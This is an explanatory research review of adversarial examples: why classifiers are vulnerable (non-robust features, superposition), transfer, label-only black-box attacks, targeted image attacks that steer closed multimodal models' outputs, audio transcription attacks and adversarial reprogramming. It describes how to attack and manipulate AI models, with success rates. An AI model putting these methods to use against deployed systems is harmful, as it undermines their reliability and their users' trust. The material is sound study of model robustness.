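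The most accurate classifier may rely mainly on non-robust features. Suppose each animal has a size score and a texture score, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Size averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Size alone identifies 84% of the animals and texture alone 98%. The best classifier weights each score by its average for dogs divided by its variance, so size gets a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can shift the texture score by 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9%. If a classifier uses only size, shifting the size score by 0.2 lowers its accuracy only from 84% to 79%.

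For this kind of problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that, if the total variance is fixed, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. The classifier is most vulnerable in directions where the data hardly vary, because a tiny change there has a large effect on its output.

### The relabelling experiment

If perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class, a network should be able to learn to recognise that class from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect":

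1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and run a targeted PGD attack on that network. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a typical change of 2.3 brightness levels per input value.
3. Label the altered image as the target class, so that a picture any person would call a cat might now have the label "ship".
4. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels only, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

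They chose targets in two ways, either at random or by shifting every class to the next on the list, so that all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dog".

| Training data for the new network | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

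Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a picture's original content is unrelated to its new label, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations might still have added weak traces of the target that a person could in principle recognise. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust network, which responds mainly to visible content, and the new network scored 25.2%.

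The lower figure for shifted targets is therefore the stronger evidence. A network that had learned from visible content would label every test cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label to 16.2%. When the perturbations came from the robust network, the result reversed, with 5.8% of the images given the correct label and 65.5% the shifted one.

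The experiment shows that perturbations aimed at a class can contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of that class and help identify them. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on these results, research groups that had doubted the finding replicated and extended it. But one successful set of perturbations does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues say other causes may exist.

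They also tried removing the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output for both. Ordinary training on a CIFAR-10 set built this way gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 was 48%, compared with 4% after ordinary training on the original images and 82% after robust training. Changing the training data alone therefore made the network more robust, though less so than robust training did.

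### Adversarial examples that contain no predictive pattern

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many adversarial examples do not depend on predictive patterns. They call these "adversarial bugs", meaning perturbations that exploit a quirk of one set of trained weights.

For their test, they trained four copies of each attacked network, using the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starting weights. A pattern that predicts the target class in the data should affect the copies too, whereas a quirk of one network should not. They measured how far the copies' average probabilities moved between the original and the altered image, and divided this by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the copies respond as if the altered image were a real picture of the other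 class, and a score near 0 means they hardly respond.

The table shows targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ budgets. The "bugs" columns give the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the training loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| Budget in brightness levels | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Bugs, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, SAM | Bugs, SAM |
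|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At 8 levels, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, almost every successful example also affected the copies. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, so it can add predictive patterns to an image that already fools the network. The attacker may therefore not have needed those patterns to change the label. At 3 levels, the ordinary network got fewer than 4% of the images right, and two fifths of the successful examples were bugs.

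Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed to leave the copies' answers unchanged, then repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones, about the level of guessing, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples. The team also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured both kinds of example slightly, as they had done with images during training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95% of the time, while 86% of the specially designed ones returned to the original label.

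The score is less reliable for examples that nobody designed to be bugs. It would count a genuine pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it, and would miss a quirk that all five networks have because they share an architecture. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum.

SAM reduced the number of bugs but did not make the predictive patterns harder to exploit. When the attack used gradients from the copies, the smallest successful change averaged 3.3 brightness levels for both the ordinary and the SAM network, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

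### Features that share directions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores features. A network can represent a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many at once so that the interference adds up.

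Suppose a layer of 20 units stores 100 features in random directions. Two directions overlap by about 0.18 on average, ignoring sign. Changing 99 of the features by 0.05 each, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, raises the reading of the remaining feature by 99 × 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.89. That feature then appears almost fully present, although nothing has activated it directly. Small changes to pixels add up in the same way in a linear classifier, but here the addition happens inside the network.

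Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 units and reconstruct them. When fewer inputs were active at once, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored.

The features in a real image network can't be counted directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as ordinary images did.

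This evidence is also compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account. If robust training makes a network stop using fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to store. Superposition would then decrease along with vulnerability, even if superposition had not caused the vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test on an artificial task. Each input holds several groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct class after an attack and count only changes that fooled the network without altering that class. With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per unit rose.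 Since the task contains no faint patterns that happen to predict the class, superposition can evidently cause vulnerability on its own.

Their formula for the best perturbation is weaker evidence, although PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits. PGD would follow that gradient with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

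Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of an image classifier. An attack that makes the classifier label a truck as a car also shifts the logits of other classes, and they tested whether overlaps between the class directions predicted those shifts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two units but 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-unit network was 59% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 89% for the ten-unit one. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-unit network, so interference in the last layer explains little about those attacks, though earlier layers may also contain superposition.

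### What would tell the accounts apart

The most direct experiment would reduce superposition in a real image network while keeping its training data, its accuracy and the patterns it uses the same. The network should become much more robust if superposition is the main cause, but remain vulnerable if the cause lies in the patterns themselves. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for intervening on superposition in real models.

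The relabelling experiment could provide another test of the two accounts. Gorton and Lewis explain its result by proposing that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features. If that is right, a network with little or no superposition should learn much less from the relabelled images than an ordinary network, because the interference would not affect it in the same way. Both networks should learn from the images if the perturbations contain patterns from real photographs. The two accounts may also describe parts of one process, since the features a network stores in shared directions could include the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues describe.

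### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer in the same study in which they named adversarial examples. They computed perturbations of handwritten digits for one classifier and tested the altered digits on others. Each row of the table shows the classifier they attacked, and each column shows the error rate of the classifier they tested. Distortion is again the root-mean-square change per pixel. The autoencoder classifier learned its features without labels.

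| Perturbation computed for | Linear classifier | Network with 100-unit layers | Network with 200-unit layers | Autoencoder classifier | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Network with 100-unit layers | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Network with 200-unit layers | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder classifier | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
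| Random noise | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |

Perturbations made for one classifier usually fool a different one at a low rate, but that rate is nearly always well above the rate for larger amounts of random noise. Transfer also depends on which network the perturbations were made for. Those made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network three times as often as the reverse.

The perturbations in the table are close to the smallest that work, so they barely cross the boundary of the classifier they were made for. Their direction can carry over to another network even when they are too small to change its output. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations with a distortion of 0.062 caused 5.9% errors on a network trained on the other half, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. Increasing the same perturbations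 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of 0.1 caused 2.7%. For a network with a different architecture but trained on the same half as the original, the increase raised the error rate from 26% to 98%.

Shared features would produce this result. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same predictive patterns, even if they start from different weights or see different examples. A perturbation that adds those patterns will then affect both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled images from their ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. Crawford and colleagues' deliberate bugs also support this explanation, because those perturbations did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

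Superposition can also explain transfer if the networks arrange their features similarly. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the correlations between inputs determined how similar these arrangements were. With independent inputs, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when inputs tended to occur in pairs, and 98% when correlations across all the classes fixed almost the whole arrangement. Transfer therefore shows that networks have something in common, but not whether they share patterns from the data or the interference between stored features.

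### Why a chosen output transfers less often

An untargeted attack succeeds on the second network if any wrong class overtakes the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class overtakes every other class. Suppose the second network gives a photograph logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", and the attacker has used another network to compute a perturbation towards "ship". The two networks share only some patterns, so the perturbation lowers "cat" to 2 but raises "ship" only to 1.5. If it also raises "dog" to 2.2, the second network classifies the photograph as "dog", so the perturbation transfers as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

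*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 30% for targeted attacks and 64% for untargeted ones on openly available models. The untargeted rate is higher, as expected, but the paper also gives a targeted rate of 63% on such models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Minimising the loss without the model's gradient

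An attacker who relies on transfer uses a white-box method to minimise the adversarial loss on a substitute model, then submits the resulting input to the victim model. Using several substitutes at once favours perturbations that work on all of them, which are less likely to depend on features specific to one model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that attacks guided by a substitute become much weaker when its architecture or its kind of data differs from the victim's.

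If the victim model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient directly. The attacker raises one input value slightly and submits the image again to see how the loss changes. For Inception v3, a full estimate would take one query for each of the 268,203 input values plus one for the original image. Practical attacks save queries by changing many pixels together, and they need only rough information about the signs of the gradient. According to Liu and colleagues, getting the signs right for the 20–30% of pixels with the largest gradients is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

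Many services return only a label, which stays constant under most small changes. The attacker can still measure a quantity that varies smoothly in most places, the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction v:

g(v) = the smallest r for which x + r · v has a wrong label

To find g(v), the attacker moves far enough along v to get a wrong label, then repeatedly halves the interval between a distance that gives the correct label and one that gives a wrong label. A shorter distance means a smaller perturbation, so g(v) replaces the loss. For a targeted attack, r is the smallest distance that gives the target label, and the search can start toward a photograph that already has that label.

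The attacker then looks for a better direction. One method, SignOpt, tries about 200 small random changes to v and tests whether each brings the boundary closer. Each test takes one query. The attacker submits the image at the old distance along the new direction, and a wrong label means that the boundary is nearer in that direction. Adding up the changes, each with a plus or minus sign set by its test result, gives an estimate of the gradient of g.

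Another method, RayS, considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, as in FGSM. It starts with all pixels moving up and reverses blocks of them, keeping each reversal that shortens the distance. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks.

The blocks matter because a random direction in high dimensions is very unlikely to be close to the gradient. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' bound is about 15 trillion random directions for an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient. The bound is loose, but even the 47 million given by a normal approximation is far too many queries. Their attack chooses its first direction from the spatial frequencies in the image, which requires no queries. It then keeps coherent regions together, because reversing a block that contains both helpful and harmful signs partly cancels the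 gain. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries.

### Transfer to closed multimodal models

Researchers have also tested transfer on commercial multimodal models, which accept pictures and answer in text. Without access to the commercial model's weights, the attacker perturbs a source picture until openly available image networks represent it much as they represent a target picture. The adversarial loss is therefore a distance between internal representations rather than a comparison of class logits. The commercial model then describes the perturbed picture, and the attack counts as successful if the description is similar enough in meaning to the target picture.

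*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduced one such attack, FOA-Attack, and tested it after smoothing the altered pictures to weaken the perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computed a single perturbation for each target and added it to many pictures. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested its attack, PRAF-Attack, on newer models, as did *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) with IAU-FOA.

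| Attack | Test | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, May 2025 | Altered pictures smoothed before the model received them | GPT-4o 72%, GPT-4.1 71%, Gemini 2.0 50%, Claude 3.7 6%, Claude 3.5 3% |
| Universal attack, January 2026 | One perturbation per target, added to new pictures | GPT-4o 61.7%, Gemini 2.0 56.7% |
| PRAF-Attack, May 2026 | Targeted transfer | Claude 4.6 69.2%, Claude 4.7 76.5% |
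| IAU-FOA, October 2026 | 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures per model | Average of 66.7% across GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The rates for Claude do not show that newer versions are easier to fool, because the 2025 test smoothed the pictures and the 2026 attacks used different methods. The attack method makes a large difference even on the same model. On GPT-5.6 Luna, IAU-FOA succeeded for 55.7% of the pairs, compared with 25.0% for the stronger of two earlier attacks.

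The universal attack shows that a perturbation does not have to depend on the details of one picture. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 85.5% of the time on the pictures used to compute the perturbation and 61.7% of the time on new ones. This fits the idea that the perturbation adds its own pattern, and that other models also respond to it. The result does not strictly test whether the models share features, because the closed models' architectures and training data are secret and may overlap with those of the substitutes.

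Success in these tests is also a looser standard than producing a chosen class label, because the attacker steers the subject of the description without determining its exact words. IAU-FOA's average similarity to the target was 54.2%. If that average covers all the pairs, the successful descriptions averaged at most 81%, and that would require every failure to score zero.

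## Chosen outputs other than class labels

The adversarial loss can aim at any output that a network computes in differentiable steps. The attacker picks a target output, defines a distance D between that target and what the network produces, and looks for a perturbation that solves

minimise D(f(x + δ), target), with the size of δ at most ε

where f(x + δ) is the network's output for the altered input. D has to be smallest when the output matches the target, and it needs a usable gradient with respect to the input. The search is much the same as for class labels. Defining D is harder, because a transcript is a string of discrete characters, and an attacker who wants a network to perform a new task has no single target output.

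### Matching another picture's internal representation

Before an image classifier computes logits, each of its layers turns the picture into a new list of numbers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made this list for one picture resemble the list for another. They took a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and minimised

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than 10 brightness levels

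where φ(x) is the list that a chosen layer produces for x.

This loss contains no label. Applying it to the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, still made the network give the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of 100 random pairs, and the network never gave it the source's label. Other networks gave the altered picture the guide's label in 97% to 100% of pairs.

The match is close but not exact. For three layers of CaffeNet, the table shows the average share of the original distance between source and guide that remained after the attack.

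| Layer | Numbers to match | 5 levels | 10 levels | 15 levels | 25 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 186,624 | 79% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Second normalisation | 43,264 | 80% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Last hidden layer | 4,096 | 32% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The last hidden layer is by far the easiest to match, but not simply because it has the fewest numbers. The second normalisation layer has fewer than a quarter as many numbers as the second convolution, yet the attack got no closer to the guide there. Depth seems to matter more than size. Early layers still follow the pixels closely, so a picture that looks like the source also produces similar values in those layers. By the later layers, small differences have had more chances to grow.

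Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation works less well here than for labels. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem, the resulting pictures kept at least 80% of the original distance in the last hidden layer. Learned patterns don't explain the result either. At a budget of 10 levels, the attack left 12% of the distance both on the trained network and on one with random orthogonal weights. With ordinary random weights, it left 26%.

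The method was less reliable on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, where the budget sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed on the last hidden layer of a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, although it could still match that network's class scores.

The transfer attacks on closed multimodal models, also called vision-language models, used a loss of this kind on substitute networks. An attacker who has the weights of the part that processes the picture needs no substitute, as in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026). The guide can also be a sentence. With an encoder such as CLIP, which maps pictures and text to the same kind of list, the attacker can maximise the cosine similarity between the altered picture's list and the sentence's. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region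 Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this under an L∞ budget. To choose the exact words of the answer, the attacker needs a loss that covers those words.

### Transcribing a recording as a chosen phrase

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a network that converts speech to text. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. It turns a sequence of frame symbols into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. For example, the frames a, a, b, –, –, b become "abb", where "–" is the blank.

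Many frame sequences can produce the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a", 0.3 for the blank (–) and 0.1 for "b". The sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all produce the phrase "a", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is minus the logarithm of this sum, here 0.33. Developers train speech networks with this loss, and a standard algorithm computes it without listing the sequences. An attacker can use the same loss with the chosen phrase in place of the true transcript.

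The budget is the perturbation's peak amplitude relative to the recording's, in decibels. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips of speech and chose ten random wrong transcripts for each, excluding any that were impossible for the length of the clip. They counted an attack as successful only if the resulting transcript matched the chosen one exactly, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table gives the average distortion for this test and several variations.

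| Target | Distortion | Share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Random phrase, margin loss for each frame | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Random phrase, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

The second row shows the benefit of a better loss. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX", minimising the CTC loss keeps strengthening A, B and C, although only the last letter has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the frame sequence found by the first attack and gave each frame its own margin loss, which stops falling once the target symbol scores highest. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, so minimising it would lower the target symbol's score.) Each frame also got its own constant c, so that one difficult character would not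 force a large change everywhere. These quieter examples are reliable only if the system picks the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, which compares several possible sequences, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it.

DeepSpeech can produce at most fifty characters per second, one for every frame. Silence is the easiest target because the attacker only has to suppress sounds. This may also be why longer recordings were easier to turn into a given phrase, because the attacker can silence the parts that are not needed and reuse the rest.

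A single gradient step could cause transcription errors but not produce a chosen phrase. In that step's direction, the CTC loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off far above the value needed to produce the phrase. Adding slight random noise to a finished example, or playing it through a loudspeaker, destroyed the chosen transcript. Examples needed about 10 dB more distortion, or three times the amplitude, to survive noise, and about 15 dB more to survive MP3 compression. According to *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023), a later method produced audio examples that still worked when played over the air.

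### Choosing the words a model writes about a picture

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already written. The loss for a chosen sentence is the targeted cross-entropy added up over all its positions:

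loss = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₘ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th target token, given the target tokens before it. If the total is below log 2 (about 0.69), every pᵢ is above one half, so a model that always writes the most likely token will produce the whole target sentence.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tested whether an attacker who has the weights could make four open models give a chosen output. They combined five questions, ten images and ten target outputs into 500 cases. In one example, the models answered "Please describe the image" with the full name of a machine-learning conference. Across their experiments, they used L∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels.

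Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% across models and questions. The average over the five questions was 94% for LLaVA and between 89% and 90% for Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. The printed rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five questions, so one row may contain a copying error.

Wang and colleagues found in a preliminary test that ordinary PGD failed on LLaVA. They attribute the failure to the projection step and to the difficulty of optimizing a loss that depends on a chain of predictions. They switched to Adam and wrote each pixel as a function that always stays within the perturbation limit, much as the earlier attack on image classifiers used tanh.

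PGD may have failed for another reason. In the printed formula, it follows the gradient of the sentence's probability, not of its logarithm. If each of 23 tokens has a probability of 0.01, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Adam would also fail with a gradient of zero, so the successful runs presumably used the logarithm, which is consistent with the minus sign in the printed update rule. Without knowing which version PGD used, we cannot tell whether the projection caused the failure.

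A second way to limit the attacker is to allow changes in only a few places. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP, an image-captioning model that divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack places a pattern on a few patches, and the same pattern has to work on every picture. Parekh optimised the pattern on a small set of photographs of people, using the cross-entropy of the sentence "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word, plus a term that increases the model's attention to the altered patches. Parekh then tested it on 50 new pictures of varied objects and scenes.

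| Word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Balloon | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| Eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |
| Wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| Average of 11 inoffensive words | 46% | 83% | 94% |

(The averages come from the rows for the individual words. The printed average for three patches, 52%, does not match them.) Seven patches cover about 1.2% of the picture. When Parekh spread the changes over separate pixels instead, reaching 98% for "balloon" required changing 27% of the pixels.

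*CaptionFool* shows that seven patches can insert a chosen word into BLIP's captions of almost any picture. The paper claims success in generating "arbitrary target captions", but its target sentences differed in only one word. One of the examples for the word "bottle" reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", most of which the attacker did not choose. The results do not show that the same patches could produce a chosen sentence, and Parekh tested no other model.

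Success rates for text outputs are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. *VisInject* (2026) scores disruption of an answer separately from injection of a chosen phrase, and counts an injection only if the phrase or a close variant appears in the reply. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which one altered picture must produce the same target answer whatever question the user asks.

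### Giving a network a different task

In all these attacks, the attacker chooses the output in advance. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, instead made image classifiers perform a task the attacker chose on inputs the attacker had not yet seen.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" first describes making an ImageNet classifier count squares. Each picture was 36 pixels a side and showed one to ten white squares on a grid with 16 positions. The researchers placed it in the centre of a 299-by-299 image and filled the surrounding frame with a computed pattern, which they call the adversarial program. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

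The loss averages over the task instead of over one input. For a small picture with correct answer y, it is

−log p(the ImageNet label assigned to y) + λ · (sum of the squared program parameters)

and Adam minimises it over many pictures, changing only the frame. The second term discourages programs that fit the training pictures too closely.

This cannot work on a linear classifier, because each logit is a weighted sum over the small picture plus a weighted sum over the frame. A fixed frame adds the same constant to a logit for every picture, so it can make the classifier favour one class but cannot change how the logits respond to the squares. In a network with non-linear layers, the frame can alter which units are active and so change how the network processes the small picture.

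Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six ImageNet networks. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on each task.

| Task | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| MNIST with the pixels shuffled | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| MNIST, networks with random weights | 10.3% to 45.4% on five networks, 93.3% on the sixth |

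The digit tests are better evidence than the counting tests because they used pictures that were not in the training data. In the counting task, sixteen positions allow only 58,650 different pictures with one to ten squares, and training used millions of samples, so it had probably included nearly every test picture. Shuffling the pixels of the digits removed any resemblance to photographs but hardly changed accuracy, so the program does not depend on the network's ability to recognise shapes.

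Training on photographs still matters, since most of the untrained networks were almost useless. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that random weights may be badly scaled, which would make a good frame hard to find. They also could not tell whether the low accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a limit on what a frame can make the network do or from a failure to find the best frame. Adversarial training offered no protection, as one network trained that way still classified digits with 97.5% accuracy.

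The main experiments set no meaningful limit on the size of the perturbation. In the digit task, the frame took up 99% of the image, and its pixel values could cover the whole range. In further tests on Inception v3, smaller frames and nearly invisible programs still worked, though accuracy was lower at least for the smaller frames. The team also scattered the digit's pixels and the program faintly across an ordinary photograph. The network still classified the hidden digits, though less accurately.

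### One perturbation, a different label for each image

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looked for a single perturbation that sends many images each to its own chosen class. Added to a cat, a tortoise and a house, for example, the same pattern should produce "tree", "plane" and "dinosaur". The loss is the average of the targeted cross-entropies:

loss = (1/n) · [−log p(t₁ given x₁ + δ) − … − log p(tₙ given xₙ + δ)]

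Fort minimised this loss with Adam on a standard ImageNet network, using random targets among the 1,000 classes. At 224 pixels a side, 200 steps were enough to reach every target for sets of up to about 160 images. The perturbations were well above the usual L∞ budget of 8 levels, but the loss did not penalise their size, so smaller ones may exist.

Larger images allowed more simultaneous targets. Averaging the logits of several networks reduced the number of targets, and training a network on random labels increased it. Patches of random noise were about as easy to attack as photographs.

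From these results Fort estimates how many separate class regions surround an image. Suppose N regions of high confidence lie within reach of each image, and each has an equal chance of belonging to any of C classes. A random perturbation then gives all n images their chosen labels with a probability of (1/C)ⁿ. To expect one success among N regions, we need

N ≥ Cⁿ

With C = 1,000 and n = 100, this gives 10³⁰⁰ regions. Fort writes the estimate as 10^O(100), meaning an exponent in the hundreds. He argues that no defender could add that many neighbouring images to a training set.

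The estimate does not follow from the experiment, because it equates the number of regions around one image with the number of different perturbations available. For example, with two classes and a single flat boundary near each of 160 images, every image has only two regions nearby. If the 160 boundaries face in independent directions, a single large enough perturbation can put each image on either side of its own boundary, so all 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of labels are possible. Fort's formula would then give at least 2¹⁶⁰ regions around each image.

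Multi-attacks show that a network's response to the same pattern varies enough between images for an attacker to set 160 labels at once. Two of Fort's other experiments give more information about the surroundings of a single image. In one, he searched for two perturbations that define a flat slice through the space around a picture of an aeroplane. He assigned a class to each of 288 points on the slice, and the resulting label map spelled "AGI" in the class "laptop" and outlined a tortoise in the class "turtle", on a background of "daisy". One image can therefore have a complicated arrangement of classes around it, although 288 points are far fewer than 10³⁰⁰ regions.

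In the other experiment, a single perturbation had to move each of 64 copies of one image, each with different random noise, to its own target class. The results matched those for 64 different images only when the noise was strong enough to reduce the probability of the original label almost to zero. With very little noise, 20 steps were not enough to separate the copies. This gives no evidence that regions of different classes are packed tightly around every point, though the search was too short to rule it out.

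### How the perturbation grows with the target

We can compare targets by the number of bits needed to specify them. One label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and 160 independent labels take about 1,600. A character chosen from 26 letters and a space takes up to 4.8 bits, so a second of speech at DeepSpeech's maximum rate takes up to 240. With a common vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens, a 12-token sentence takes up to 180 bits. Real sentences contain less information because each word makes some of the next ones more likely.

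A linear model gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose each of n requirements takes a perturbation of L2 length r on its own, and these perturbations are at right angles to one another. Meeting all the requirements takes their sum, which has a length of

r · √n

so 160 labels would need about 12.6 times the length needed for one. In the earlier attack on Inception v3, one random label took a typical change of 0.47 brightness levels. Multiplied by 12.6, that is about 6 levels. The largest change to any pixel would be greater, which is consistent with Fort's perturbations exceeding 8 levels, though he attacked a different network and did not look for the smallest change.

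In attacks on speech recognition, the number of characters per second can matter more than the total number of characters. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character added only about 0.1 dB of distortion, or 1.2% in amplitude. A likely reason is that characters occupy different moments of the recording, so the attacker can use the full distortion budget again for each one. At 50 characters per second, this advantage disappears. The distortion was then −18 dB, ten times the amplitude of the −38 dB distortion for ordinary phrases under a similar loss.

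Matching a target's internal features more closely requires a larger change to the image. Raising the limit on the change from 5 to 10 levels per pixel reduced the remaining distance in CaffeNet's last hidden layer from 32% to 12%, but raising it from 15 to 25 only reduced the distance from 7% to 5%. Reprogramming can't be compared on the same scale. The instruction "count the squares" is short but determines the right answer for tens of thousands of pictures, and the size of the change it requires depends on how easily the network's existing weights can carry it out.

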